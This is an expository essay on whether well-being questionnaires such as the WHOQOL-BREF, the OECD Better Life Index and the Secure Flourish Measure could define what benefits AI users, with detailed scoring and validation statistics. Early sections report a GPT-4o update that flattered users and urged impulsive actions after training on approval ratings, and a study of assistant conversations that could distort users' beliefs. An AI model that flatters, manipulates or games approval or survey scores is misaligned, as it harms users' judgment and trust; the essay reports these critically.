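# Using validated well-being surveys to define what is good for AI users

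## What would it mean to let a survey define what is good for users?

A well-being survey is a standard questionnaire that researchers use to score how well people's lives are going. Health bodies, economists and psychologists built the best-known ones to compare patients, countries and policies. Some researchers now want developers of AI assistants to use them too, because a developer who says that an assistant benefits people needs to define what counts as a benefit.

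A developer most clearly needs a definition of what is good for users when deciding whether a new version of an assistant is better for them than the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI got this decision wrong with an update to GPT-4o, the model then running in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It tried the update with a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences between answers and patterns of use all looked good. Some expert testers inside the company felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user data and released the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

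Approval can mislead in larger samples too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really theirs, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these outcomes got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human wish to defer. Either way, a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, so a developer who wants to know whether that person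 is better off needs another measure.

Time spent is no better as a measure of what is good for users. Someone who sorts out a tax form in four minutes and leaves has probably done better than someone who needed an hour. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) agrees that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign of usefulness, but people also come back daily to things they would like to give up.

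### The proposal

Under this proposal, anything that raises people's scores on an accepted well-being instrument counts as a benefit. An instrument is a fixed set of questions or indicators with rules for scoring them. The leading candidates are the World Health Organization's WHOQOL-BREF, the Better Life Index of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and the Secure Flourish Measure, which researchers use in the Global Flourishing Study, a large international panel.

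VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, argue for the last of these. Their measure has twelve questions, or *items*, with two for each of six *domains*. The domains are parts of life that get separate scores: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Combining the domain scores into one number gives a *composite score*. The measure is meant to measure flourishing, which VanderWeele and Teubner define as the degree to which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings. Psychologists call something like this, which nobody can observe directly, a *construct*.

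If OpenAI had followed the proposal in April 2025, it might have randomly assigned users to the old or new version, given both groups the questionnaire some weeks later, and released the update only if the new version's group scored higher.

Others would go further. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want flourishing to be a primary test of success for AI and also part of what AI systems maximise. They write the objective as

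$$R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$$

where Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As advanced AI makes goods abundant, they think β should approach 1. The same paper has a warning that the framework is not a ready-made reward function and should not run as a single number that overrides rights and duties. These two positions sit awkwardly together, and the warning is the more careful of them.

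In the forum post *Toward an empirical science of AI character*, Courtney Bigony proposes something similar for training a model's character. The post promotes an index that Bigony co-created, which pairs 33 constructs and their survey items with signs to look for in an assistant's behaviour. Developers could grade training data with it and later follow users over time. To Bigony's knowledge, nobody has yet tested whether an assistant trained this way improves its users' flourishing.

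The proposal has several advantages. The survey questions are public, so outsiders can read them and object to them, which they can't do with the private signals that shape a commercial model. Researchers have tested the questions on large numbers of people in many countries. The people who wrote them were not selling an AI assistant. VanderWeele has a stake in the instrument, which he helped develop, and Bigony has one in the newer index, but this is a milder conflict of interest than a company's stake in its own product.

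A developer can instead write its own account of what is good for users. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They count flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and honesty and support for a person's growth as care. They accept reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection. An account like this can guide a single reply, which a questionnaire about someone's whole life cannot easily do. But it yields no score, so outsiders have no ready way to find out whether users are better off, and the company that sells the product also wrote the standard.

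Governments also provide a precedent. Ruan and colleagues cite 2021 UK Treasury guidance that lets officials value a policy by how much it changes people's life satisfaction and for how long. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. Because this precedent relies on one summary question, it lends less support to a list of six domains.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

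Whether a survey could define benefit depends on what benefit is. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into three kinds, a classification that has become standard.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The view is plausible because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you, for the rest of your life, the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without your ever suspecting that it wasn't real. Many people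 would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against treating this as a quick refutation. A hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure overall if they believe their activities matter in themselves, so the reluctance may itself have a hedonist justification. For a hedonist, the update that made GPT-4o flattering was bad for its users only if it left them feeling worse in the long run.

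On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists came to favour this view because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. Judging what is good for users by ratings and usage figures belongs to the same tradition, since it treats what people choose as a sign of what is good for them. Parfit's best-known objection to desire theories applies closely to these measures. In his example, someone injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an intense desire for another dose, which is always available. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction makes you much better off, which hardly anyone believes. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. Other philosophers count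 only the desires a person would have if fully informed. A difficulty for their view is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all the alternatives and still wants above all to count blades of grass.

On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty. Critics often complain that such lists are elitist, because a philosopher has no standing to tell a contented person that they lack something. Defenders can reply by putting autonomy on the list, or by saying that a listed good benefits only those who also want or enjoy it. They can also point out that believing something is good for people doesn't entitle anyone to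 force it on them.

A questionnaire with several domains resembles an objective list in that the researcher chooses the same domains for everyone, but respondents judge for themselves how well they are doing in each. A respondent who cares nothing for character still gets a character score. VanderWeele and Teubner even describe five of their six domains as ends in their own right, with financial security as a means to them. But because the scores are self-reported, a man whose friends privately despise him and hide it well may get full marks for relationships, even though his life contains a serious evil on Parfit's list.

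That mixture lets a developer use the instrument without first settling the old dispute over what well-being is. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, observe that any theorist accepts that how people feel and judge their lives matters to well-being, even if other things matter too. Laukkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, likewise decline to choose among the theories and treat flourishing as an interplay of many elements. Not choosing does little harm in most lives, since friends and good health are pleasant, wanted and on everyone's list of goods. But the theories disagree about the value of contentment that depends on deception, cravings that are easy to satisfy, and comfort that has no real basis. An assistant that is agreeable and always available could produce a lot of all three.

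### Evidence or definition

Someone who bases a claim of benefit on a survey might mean that a high score is evidence of a good life, or that a good life consists in having a high score. The survey defines what is good only in the second case.

Suppose an assistant persuades lonely users that a few distant acquaintances are close friends, and their relationship scores go up. If we treat the scores as evidence of good relationships, we can say they are misleading here, and check by talking to the users or to people who know them. If we treat the scores as the definition of good relationships, we have to say that the users' relationships improved, unless the scores were miscalculated.

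Alexandrova and Haybron criticize the way psychologists test questionnaires, but their argument also gives a reason to think the definition claim is wrong. Two measures of well-being can both pass the usual statistical tests and still lead to different conclusions about what matters. In one large global survey, people's overall evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely than their reports of feelings did. The reports of feelings better tracked other things, such as whether people had friends to count on or had chosen how to spend their time. More correlations will not show which measure is better. To decide that, researchers have to ask what well-being is and what a good measure of it should track, and that question makes sense only if well-being is something other than the score.

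Supporters of the proposal mostly treat survey scores as evidence of benefit, not as its definition. VanderWeele and Teubner call their six domains "in no way exhaustive" and say that such metrics will always be imperfect. But a company can adopt a definition without stating one. If it always releases the version that scores higher, and nothing else can overturn the result, then the score defines benefit inside that company, whatever its staff believe. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025, when it followed its metrics over evidence from expert testers. Ruan and colleagues propose rules that would make this harder. A deployment should go ahead only if, among other conditions, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, and the result survives a change of weights and measures.

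### Measure or target

A developer can use a score as a measure, to learn how a system affects people without training the system on the result, or as a target, by training or selecting a system so that the score rises. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest using their questionnaire as a measure in randomized trials of AI products. They also suggest training language models to direct people towards the six domains. This is a looser kind of target, since the training would not require any user's answers. The formula that Ruan and colleagues propose makes flourishing a target outright, because it includes F in the objective.

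The GPT-4o update shows how easily the same measure can end up being used both to train a model and to evaluate it. During training, developers score a model's responses with reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company also checks thumbs ratings when it tests a new version on a small number of users. Those users seemed to like the update, but this was weaker evidence than it looked, because training had already pushed the model towards winning users' approval.

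Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise for it, and this could happen to a well-being questionnaire. Developers can optimise for the questionnaire by training on it. They also do so, though with much less pressure, if they build twenty versions, give each to a group of users and release the one with the highest score. This is a concern for anyone who takes the score as evidence of a good life, but not for anyone who takes it as the definition, since on that view there is nothing else for the score to track.

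## What do the three instruments ask, and how are they scored?

The questions and scoring rules determine what can raise a score, whether a developer uses it as a measure or as a target. The WHOQOL-BREF and the Secure Flourish Measure are questionnaires that people fill in about their own lives. The Better Life Index scores whole countries, so a developer could borrow its list of what matters in life but could not use it to measure how a particular user is doing.

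### The WHOQOL-BREF

The World Health Organization wanted to go beyond counting deaths and diseases when assessing patients. Researchers already had questionnaires on how illness limits people's daily activities, but *WHOQOL-BREF* (Harper, 1996), the instrument's manual, argues that these did not assess quality of life itself. Most also came from North America or the United Kingdom, and translating them for use elsewhere took a long time and gave poor results.

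The WHOQOL Group, the international team that developed the instrument, defined quality of life as how people perceive their position in life, given the culture and values around them and their own goals, expectations, standards and concerns. Respondents are instructed on the form to keep their own standards and hopes in mind. Two people in the same circumstances can therefore give different answers without either being wrong.

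The manual warns readers not to equate quality of life in this sense with health status, life satisfaction, mental state or even well-being. A developer can still treat the scores as evidence about users' well-being, since most of the questions concern things that matter to it. But using the scores to define well-being would go against the manual.

Fifteen research centres, in cities including Bangkok, Harare, Seattle and Zagreb, developed the questionnaire at the same time. Each centre held focus groups of health professionals, patients and healthy people to decide which aspects of life, or *facets*, it should cover. Each group then wrote up to six questions per facet. The WHOQOL Group pooled the questions, merged those that meant the same thing, and kept 236 questions on 29 facets. The centres tested these on 4,802 people, about 300 per centre. From the results, the WHOQOL Group chose 100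 questions for the long form, the WHOQOL-100, with four on each of 24 facets and four on overall quality of life and general health.

The centres aimed to recruit 250 people with a disease or impairment for every 50 who were well. That mix suits a medical instrument but is far from typical of people who use an AI assistant. Some of the questions also reflect the medical purpose, such as the one on how much medical treatment a person needs to function in daily life.

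A hundred questions are too many for a large study in which quality of life is only one thing of interest. *Development of the World Health Organization WHOQOL-BREF Quality of Life Assessment* (Harper, Power and the WHOQOL Group, 1998) describes how the group shortened the list. For each facet, they kept the question whose answers correlated most strongly with the total score. A panel then reviewed these 24 questions and replaced six. It replaced three about people's surroundings because they correlated too closely with the psychological questions, and three others because it thought a different question captured the facet better. Adding two general questions brought the total to 26.

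The group had planned to sort the facets into six domains. After analysing the data it settled on four:

- **Physical health (7 questions):** pain, need for medical treatment, energy, getting around, sleep, daily activities and capacity for work.
- **Psychological (6 questions):** enjoyment of life, meaning, concentration, acceptance of one's appearance, satisfaction with oneself, and negative feelings such as despair or anxiety.
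- **Social relationships (3 questions):** personal relationships, sex life and support from friends.
- **Environment (8 questions):** safety, healthy surroundings, money, access to information, leisure, home, health services and transport.

The two general questions ask people to rate their quality of life and their satisfaction with their health. They stand outside the four domains.

Because each facet has only one question, some questions cover a broad subject. For example, the question on whether life feels meaningful is the only one for spirituality, religion and personal beliefs. An AI assistant could also affect some answers much more directly than others. It might raise users' ratings of their access to information just by being available to answer questions, but it can do little to improve local transport.

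#### How the scoring works

Respondents think about the last two weeks and answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5. On most questions a higher number is better. Three questions run the other way: those on pain, medical treatment and negative feelings. For these the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The domain score is the average answer multiplied by four, which puts it on a scale from 4 to 20 and makes it comparable with scores from the WHOQOL-100. Researchers often convert it again, to a scale from 0 to 100. If $\bar{x}$ is the average answer in a domain, the two scores are

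$$D = 4\bar{x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{100} = \frac{D - 4}{16}\times 100$$

Suppose a woman answers 4 on her personal relationships, 3 on her sex life and 4 on the support she gets from friends. Her average is 3.67, which becomes 14.67 on the first scale and 66.7 on the second.

Scoring her form by hand with the manual's conversion table gives a different result, because the table rounds 14.67 up to 15, which it converts to 69. If one of her answers drops by one step, the exact score falls by 8.3 points, but the table score falls by 13, from 69 to 56. This hardly matters to a doctor who wants a rough picture of a patient. In a trial of two versions of an assistant, researchers should use the exact formula, because the average difference might be only a few points.

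Each answer also counts for more in a domain with fewer questions. Moving one step on a social question changes the social score by 8.3 points out of 100, while the same step on an environment question changes the environment score by only 3.1 points, because that domain averages eight answers. If a few users felt slightly better about their friends, the social average could therefore rise more than the environment average would if the same number felt slightly safer.

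Under the manual's rules, researchers discard any form missing more than a fifth of its answers. On other forms, they replace each missing answer with the average of the person's other answers in the same domain. The manual's scoring code needs only two of the three social answers, so someone who skips the question about their sex life still gets a social score, based on the other two.

The manual has no rule for combining the four domain scores into one. Researchers report the four scores and examine the two general questions separately. A developer who wanted one number to choose between two versions of an assistant would have to invent a way to combine the domains or rely on the single question about overall quality of life.

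Harper expected researchers to use the WHOQOL-BREF in clinical trials, to follow how quality of life changes during treatment. A randomized trial of an assistant has much the same design, so the questionnaire suits the proposal well in this respect. *Validation of the WHOQOL-Bref* (Kalfoss, Reidunsdatter and colleagues, 2021) counts around 100 culturally adapted translations. WHO offers many of them on its website but did not create them and takes no responsibility for their accuracy, so a company with users worldwide would need to check the translations it relied on.

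### The Better Life Index

The OECD released the Better Life Index in 2011, together with a framework for judging whether life in its member countries is improving. The index lets website visitors compare countries based on what they care about. In November 2025, the OECD (2025) launched an updated version as part of its Well-being Data Monitor, a set of online dashboards with more than 80 indicators.

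Before the update, the OECD compared countries on eleven topics. The update replaced these with eleven dimensions that closely match them but use the current framework's names. The OECD's *Reader's guide* lists and defines the two or three headline indicators for each dimension.

| Dimension since 2025 | Earlier topic | Headline indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Income and wealth | Income | Household income; household wealth; income of the richest fifth relative to the poorest fifth |
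| Work and job quality | Jobs | Employment rate; gender wage gap; share of employees who usually work 50 hours or more a week |
| Housing | Housing | Share of income left after housing costs; share of households in overcrowded homes |
| Health | Health | Life expectancy; deaths from suicide, alcohol abuse and drug overdose |
| Knowledge and skills | Education | Maths scores of 15-year-olds; share of 15-year-olds with low skills |
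| Environmental quality | Environment | Exposure to air pollution; exposure to extreme heat |
| Subjective well-being | Life satisfaction | Average life satisfaction; share of people with more negative than positive feelings in a typical day |
| Safety | Safety | Homicides; gap between men and women in feeling safe |
| Work-life balance | Work-life balance | Time off; gap between men and women in total hours worked |
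| Social connections | Community | Time spent with other people; share of people with nobody to count on |
| Civic engagement | Civic engagement | Voter turnout; share of people who feel they have no say in government |

These figures come in dollars, years, percentages and test scores, so the OECD has to put them on a common scale before it can average them. The OECD converts each value $x$ into a number between 0 and 1:

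$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

For something bad, such as homicide, it subtracts the result from 1. Suppose average life satisfaction runs from 6 in the least satisfied country to 8 in the most satisfied. A country at 7.3, the average the OECD reports for its members in 2023, would score (7.3 − 6) / (8 − 6), or 0.65.

The OECD describes the final score as a country's performance relative to others. If the minimum and maximum are the worst and best values among the countries compared, a country's score can change even if its own results stay the same. In the example, if the lowest average fell from 6 to 5, the score of the country at 7.3 would rise from 0.65 to 0.77.

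Next, the OECD averages the indicators within each dimension, giving them equal weight. The score for work and job quality, for example, is the sum of its three converted indicators divided by three. The visitor then decides how much each dimension counts, by rating it from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important). The weight of a dimension is its rating divided by the sum of all eleven ratings. If $r_i$ is the rating of dimension $i$ and $d_i$ is the country's score on it, the overall score is

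$$S = \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

In the OECD's example, a visitor gives 10 to knowledge and skills and 5 to each of the other ten dimensions. The ratings add up to 60, so each of the other ten gets a weight of 5/60, or 8.3 per cent. Knowledge and skills gets twice that, but still only 10/60, or 16.7 per cent.

All the ratings are 5 until the visitor changes them, so each dimension starts out counting for one eleventh of the score. Life satisfaction, which is people's own assessment of their lives, is one of two indicators in its dimension, so it makes up about 4.5 per cent of the default score. The gender wage gap is one of three indicators in its dimension and makes up about 3 per cent.

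#### Why it cannot score a user

Thirteen of the 24 headline indicators measure inequality, either as a gap between groups, such as the gender wage gap, or as the share of people below some threshold, such as the overcrowding rate. These indicators describe populations rather than individuals, as do many of the others, such as homicides and voter turnout. Household income, as the OECD (2026) defines it, also comes from national accounts, not from asking people what they earn.

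Some of the indicators do come from surveys, and a developer could ask its users the same questions, such as how satisfied they are with their lives, whether they have someone to count on in times of trouble, and whether they feel safe walking alone at night. But this would be a new questionnaire, so the developer would need to test it and devise scoring rules for it, and could not rely on the reputation of the Better Life Index.

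The index would also be a poor way to study the effect of AI on whole countries. Three of its indicators rely on surveys of how people spend their time, which countries rarely conduct. For most countries the latest survey dates from before 2018, and for some it dates from as far back as 2006, long before today's AI assistants existed. The OECD uses estimates to fill in about 8 per cent of the data points, where the actual data are missing. It also warns against comparing different versions of the index, so a researcher could not measure change by comparing a country's score from before the 2025 revision with its current one.

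The index can give developers a public list of topics to ask about. The list includes civic engagement as well as knowledge and skills, and the Secure Flourish Measure has no question on either. An assistant might plausibly affect both, by teaching people or by doing their thinking for them.

### The Secure Flourish Measure

The Global Flourishing Study follows over 200,000 people through yearly surveys by the polling company Gallup. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) define flourishing as VanderWeele and Teubner do, including "the contexts in which that person lives". They refer to its "relative attainment" because people can be nearer to the ideal or further from it, but nobody reaches it completely. They also think that flourishing has an objective side, although surveys more easily capture the subjective one.

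VanderWeele and colleagues include contexts in their definition of flourishing, which makes it broader than well-being. Well-being is how a person's own life is going, while flourishing also includes the state of their community and environment. But the composite score covers only the individual side because, they explain, cultures probably agree more about what is good for an individual than about the right kind of community or government. If an assistant made its users more content while they withdrew from local clubs and committees, the score could go up even as their communities declined.

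#### The twelve questions

Respondents answer all twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

For happiness, people rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole "these days" and how happy or unhappy they usually feel. For health, they rate their physical health and their mental health. For meaning, they rate how worthwhile the things they do in life feel and how far they agree that "I understand my purpose in life". For character, they say how true it is that they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations, and that they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. For relationships, they say how far they agree that "I am content with my friendships and relationships" and that those relationships are as satisfying as they would want. The last two questions ask how often they worry about meeting normal monthly living expenses and how often they worry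 about safety, food or housing. On both, 10 means they never worry.

The wording matters for an AI assistant because conversation can change how people see themselves as well as how they live. On the character questions, people rate their own virtue. An assistant that constantly praised its users' decisions might raise their scores without making them kinder or more patient. The financial questions are about worry rather than money, so an assistant could raise the score by helping someone draw up a budget or by persuading them that their debts are nothing to worry about.

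#### Why money counts as a means

VanderWeele chose the first five domains because people generally value each of them as an end in itself and nearly everyone wants them. According to *The development of the Global Flourishing Study questionnaire*, financial stability is arguably not an end in itself, since wealth is only valuable for what people can get with it. VanderWeele included it as a sixth domain because it helps people keep the other five over time, and the word "secure" in the measure's name refers to it.

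Scoring finances alongside the ends they serve could count the same benefit twice. If an assistant helps a man get out of debt, and he then sleeps better and argues less with his wife, the gain shows up under health and relationships as well as finances. But a trial might end after two months, before his greater security has had time to improve the rest of his life. An important benefit could then appear only in his answers to the financial questions. A sensible compromise is to report the result both with and without those questions. VanderWeele and colleagues do this in their own study because they take no position on whether material resources are part of well-being or only a cause of it.

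#### How the scoring works

Researchers usually average the two answers in each domain and report the six averages separately. For a composite score, VanderWeele and colleagues average all twelve answers, so each domain counts for one sixth of the score. Zambelli, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, describe an average across the domains as a crude assessment of how someone is doing.

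Suppose someone who worries constantly about money answers 8 to each of the first ten questions and 2 to each of the last two, which are about finances. The composite score is (80 + 4) / 12, or 7. Without the financial questions, it is 8. In the first round of the study, leaving out those questions moves Mexico from fourth to second place among the 22 countries and territories.

The composite can also hide losses. If an assistant raised its users' happiness by one point and lowered their contentment with relationships by one point, the composite would stay the same. A developer who looked only at the composite would conclude that the assistant had no effect, but the six separate scores would show both changes.

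#### The survey around it

The twelve questions are part of a much longer survey, the Global Flourishing Study, which has 109 different questions. Participants answer 43 when they join and 71 every year, with five in both sets. The questions beyond the twelve cover subjects such as suffering, discrimination, freedom, trust and religion.

In 2019, researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities drafted 103 questions. They started with VanderWeele's twelve questions, added 22 from Gallup's world poll, and drew on an American questionnaire about religion and spirituality, a subject of particular interest to the team and its funders. Specialists in different domains of flourishing also proposed questions for this draft. Nine scholars from a range of countries then commented on it, and experts on translation and survey design reviewed the questions at a meeting in Oxford in March 2020.

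Next, the team posted the draft online and invited anyone to respond. Comments from 133 named scholars filled 176 pages, and the team changed, dropped or added 26 questions in response. Gallup's survey designers later helped shorten the questionnaire, aiming for about 20 minutes, and the team dropped 14 more questions. Translators produced versions for every country. Interviewers then asked ten people in each country, and twenty in India, how they understood the questions and how hard they were to answer. In June 2021, another 1,162 people took part in pretests.

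The interviews revealed some misunderstandings. One question was about a sense of belonging to the "local community", and people in many countries were unsure which community it meant. The final version is about belonging in one's country, which is clearer but a different question. Another was about whether people were free to pursue what mattered most to them. Some respondents thought of family duties, others of money, and others of pandemic restrictions or restrictions on women. The team reworded this question too, and in total revised or adapted 30 of the 109 questions.

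The twelve questions of the Secure Flourish Measure were the foundation of the survey, so the team carried them into the final version unchanged. Scholars and interviewees around the world did much more to shape the survey's other questions. The team acknowledges that its framework of flourishing comes from a Western setting, which critics might see as a limitation, but says the study is at least as open to other perspectives as comparable projects. That may well be true, but a developer who uses only the twelve questions gets the part of the survey that those perspectives changed least.

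### Comparing the three

The two personal questionnaires also differ in the period they cover. The WHOQOL-BREF asks about the last two weeks, and its manual suggests a longer period, such as four weeks, for chronic conditions like arthritis. The Secure Flourish Measure uses phrases such as "these days", "usually" and "in general", so respondents decide how far back to look. Answers to the WHOQOL-BREF would be easier to interpret for a developer who wants to know how users have been since an update two weeks ago. The more general wording matters less in a study that follows people over several years.

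| | WHOQOL-BREF | Better Life Index (2025 version) | Secure Flourish Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit scored** | A person | A country | A person |
| **Number of items** | 26 questions | 24 headline indicators | 12 questions |
| **Domains** | Four: physical health, psychological, social relationships, environment | Eleven: income and wealth, work and job quality, housing, health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, subjective well-being, safety, work-life balance, social connections, civic engagement | Six: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial security |
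| **Source of the data** | Self-report | Official statistics, school tests and population surveys | Self-report |
| **Time frame** | The last two weeks | Latest available data, from different years for different indicators | No fixed period |
| **Result** | Four separate scores, from 4 to 20 or from 0 to 100 | One score from 0 to 1, with weights that the visitor chooses | Six scores from 0 to 10, and often their average |

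## What does it take to validate such an instrument, and what does that prove?

Supporters of the WHOQOL-BREF and the Secure Flourish Measure often point out that researchers have validated them. Validation means gathering evidence that an instrument's scores behave as they should if it measures its construct. According to Alexandrova and Haybron, researchers usually define the construct, choose the questions and scoring, and then test the questionnaire on a sample of people.

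### Reliability

Someone whose life has not changed should get about the same score next week as this week. Researchers can check this by giving people the questionnaire twice. It is cheaper to ask once and see whether the answers to related questions agree. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If there are two questions whose answers each have a variance of 4, and the answers are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 8 and alpha is 0. If the answers correlate at 0.5, the totals have a variance of 12 and alpha is 0.67. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70.

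Xia, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of life of Chinese urban community residents*, gave the WHOQOL-BREF to 1,052 adults in Guangzhou and compared their results with those of 11,830 people in 23 countries. Kalfoss and colleagues gave it to 654 adults in Norway. The alphas were:

| Domain | Questions | 23 countries | Norway | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 7 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
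| Psychological | 6 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Social relationships | 3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Environment | 8 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The social domain is the weakest in the international and Norwegian data. Kalfoss and colleagues suggest that this may be because it has so few questions, and the arithmetic supports them. When questions have similar variances, alpha depends only on how many there are and on their average correlation, $\bar{r}$:

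$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

The Norwegian figures imply an average correlation between questions of about 0.35 in both the social and the environment domains. With eight equally correlated questions instead of three, the social domain would have an alpha of about 0.81, the same as the environment domain. The social questions therefore agree with each other well enough, but the score is noisier because there are only three of them. That is inconvenient for a developer, because an assistant could plausibly affect people's relationships.

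Cronbach's alpha rises when answers to a survey's questions agree more closely, whether or not the questions cover what matters. In Guangzhou, the alpha for physical health would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71 if Xia and colleagues had dropped the questions on pain and dependence on medication, but hardly anyone would call the remaining questions a better measure of physical health.

A high alpha does not show that a survey's questions measure a single thing. In *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, Ha, Weziak-Bialowolska and colleagues (2026) gave the Secure Flourish Measure to 1,217 Korean adults. The twelve questions had an alpha of 0.88, but a model in which they all reflect one underlying quality fit the answers poorly. Ha and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not check whether scores stay stable over time, which a developer would need to know to compare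 users' scores before and after an update.

### Factor structure

The scoring rules assume that certain questions belong together. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which treats each answer as the result of an unobserved factor plus error:

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

$F$ is the person's level on the factor, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly question $i$ reflects it. On standardised scales, two questions that share a factor should correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. In the Korean data, the two relationship questions have loadings of 0.92 and 0.97, which implies a correlation of 0.89, so the second question adds little to the first. The two character questions, with loadings of 0.69 and 0.56, should correlate at only 0.39.

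Researchers then compare the correlations that a model implies with the ones they observe. A common measure of the mismatch is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), and researchers usually want it below 0.06 or 0.08.

The WHOQOL-BREF's four domains do not pass this test easily. In Norway, a one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.113 and a four-factor model had 0.087, so the second fitted better but neither fitted well. Kalfoss and colleagues then allowed three pairs of questions, such as those on pain and medical treatment, to have something in common besides their domain. They chose these changes using half of the sample, where the RMSEA fell to 0.059, and checked them on the other half, where it was 0.075. They recommend the four domains for Norway, but they also cite studies of people with heart disease and other illnesses in which only a one-factor model fitted acceptably,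 and an Australian study whose final model had two factors. They suggest that people who are ill may see their quality of life more as a whole.

Part of the difficulty is that the domains overlap so much. In the modified Norwegian model, the psychological and social factors correlate at 0.89. A developer would still want separate scores, even where a single factor fits, because the correlation is measured across people at one moment, and one factor could change without the other. Height and weight, for example, are correlated across a population, but a diet changes only weight.

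For the Secure Flourish Measure, Ha and colleagues compared three models. A single factor fit poorly (RMSEA 0.209), while six correlated factors (0.035) and six factors with a general factor behind them (0.049) fit well. This supports the six domains, but they were not equally distinct. Happiness and life satisfaction, mental health, and meaning clustered closely and contributed most to the general factor. If the Korean total is treated as a measure of one thing, it mostly measures what those three domains have in common.

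The character questions distinguished least well between people with high and low overall flourishing. They also had the highest average scores of the twelve questions, at 7.0 and 6.5 out of 10, and Ha and colleagues suspect that some respondents were trying to look good. They also suggest that Koreans may separate personal well-being from a relational kind that includes character and relationships. The evidence for this is weaker, since none of their exploratory analyses grouped the four character and relationship questions separately from the rest.

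*A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany* (Sattler, Wilkinson and Lee, 2023) reports a simpler pattern, with one factor covering the ten questions that are not about finances and a second covering the two that are. The researchers found this pattern in a sample of 192 people and confirmed it in another of 13,268. In the smaller sample, the character questions again had weak loadings, about 0.3, so the common factor accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers to them.

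In the largest comparison, Zambelli and colleagues tested six models on the 22-country data from the Global Flourishing Study. Some of the models include direct links between questions, which are correlations between two answers that remain when the other answers are held constant.

| Model | How it accounts for the twelve answers | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six related factors | One factor for each domain | 39 | 0.05 |
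| Bifactor | Domain factors, plus a common factor behind every question | 42 | 0.06 |
| Second-order | A general factor behind the six domain factors | 48 | 0.06 |
| Latent network | Domain factors with direct links between them | 39 | 0.05 |
| Residual network | One common factor, plus direct links between questions | 12 | 0.00 |
| Network | Direct links between questions and no factors | 5 | 0.00 |

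Zambelli and colleagues judged the network model the best, but it had many more adjustable numbers with which to fit the data. It uses 61 to reproduce the 66 correlations among the twelve questions, leaving only the 5 degrees of freedom shown in the table, while the model with six related factors uses 27. The network also scored better on measures that penalise extra numbers, but with over 200,000 respondents that penalty is small compared with the effect of even a slight misfit. The residual network did about as well, although the software had trouble settling on its estimates. The six-factor model also met the usual standards, so these results give no reason to abandon the six domains.

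In the factor models, a score measures something underlying the answers. In the network model, there is no such underlying factor, and "flourishing" is just a name for a set of things that tend to occur together, so a composite score only summarizes its parts.

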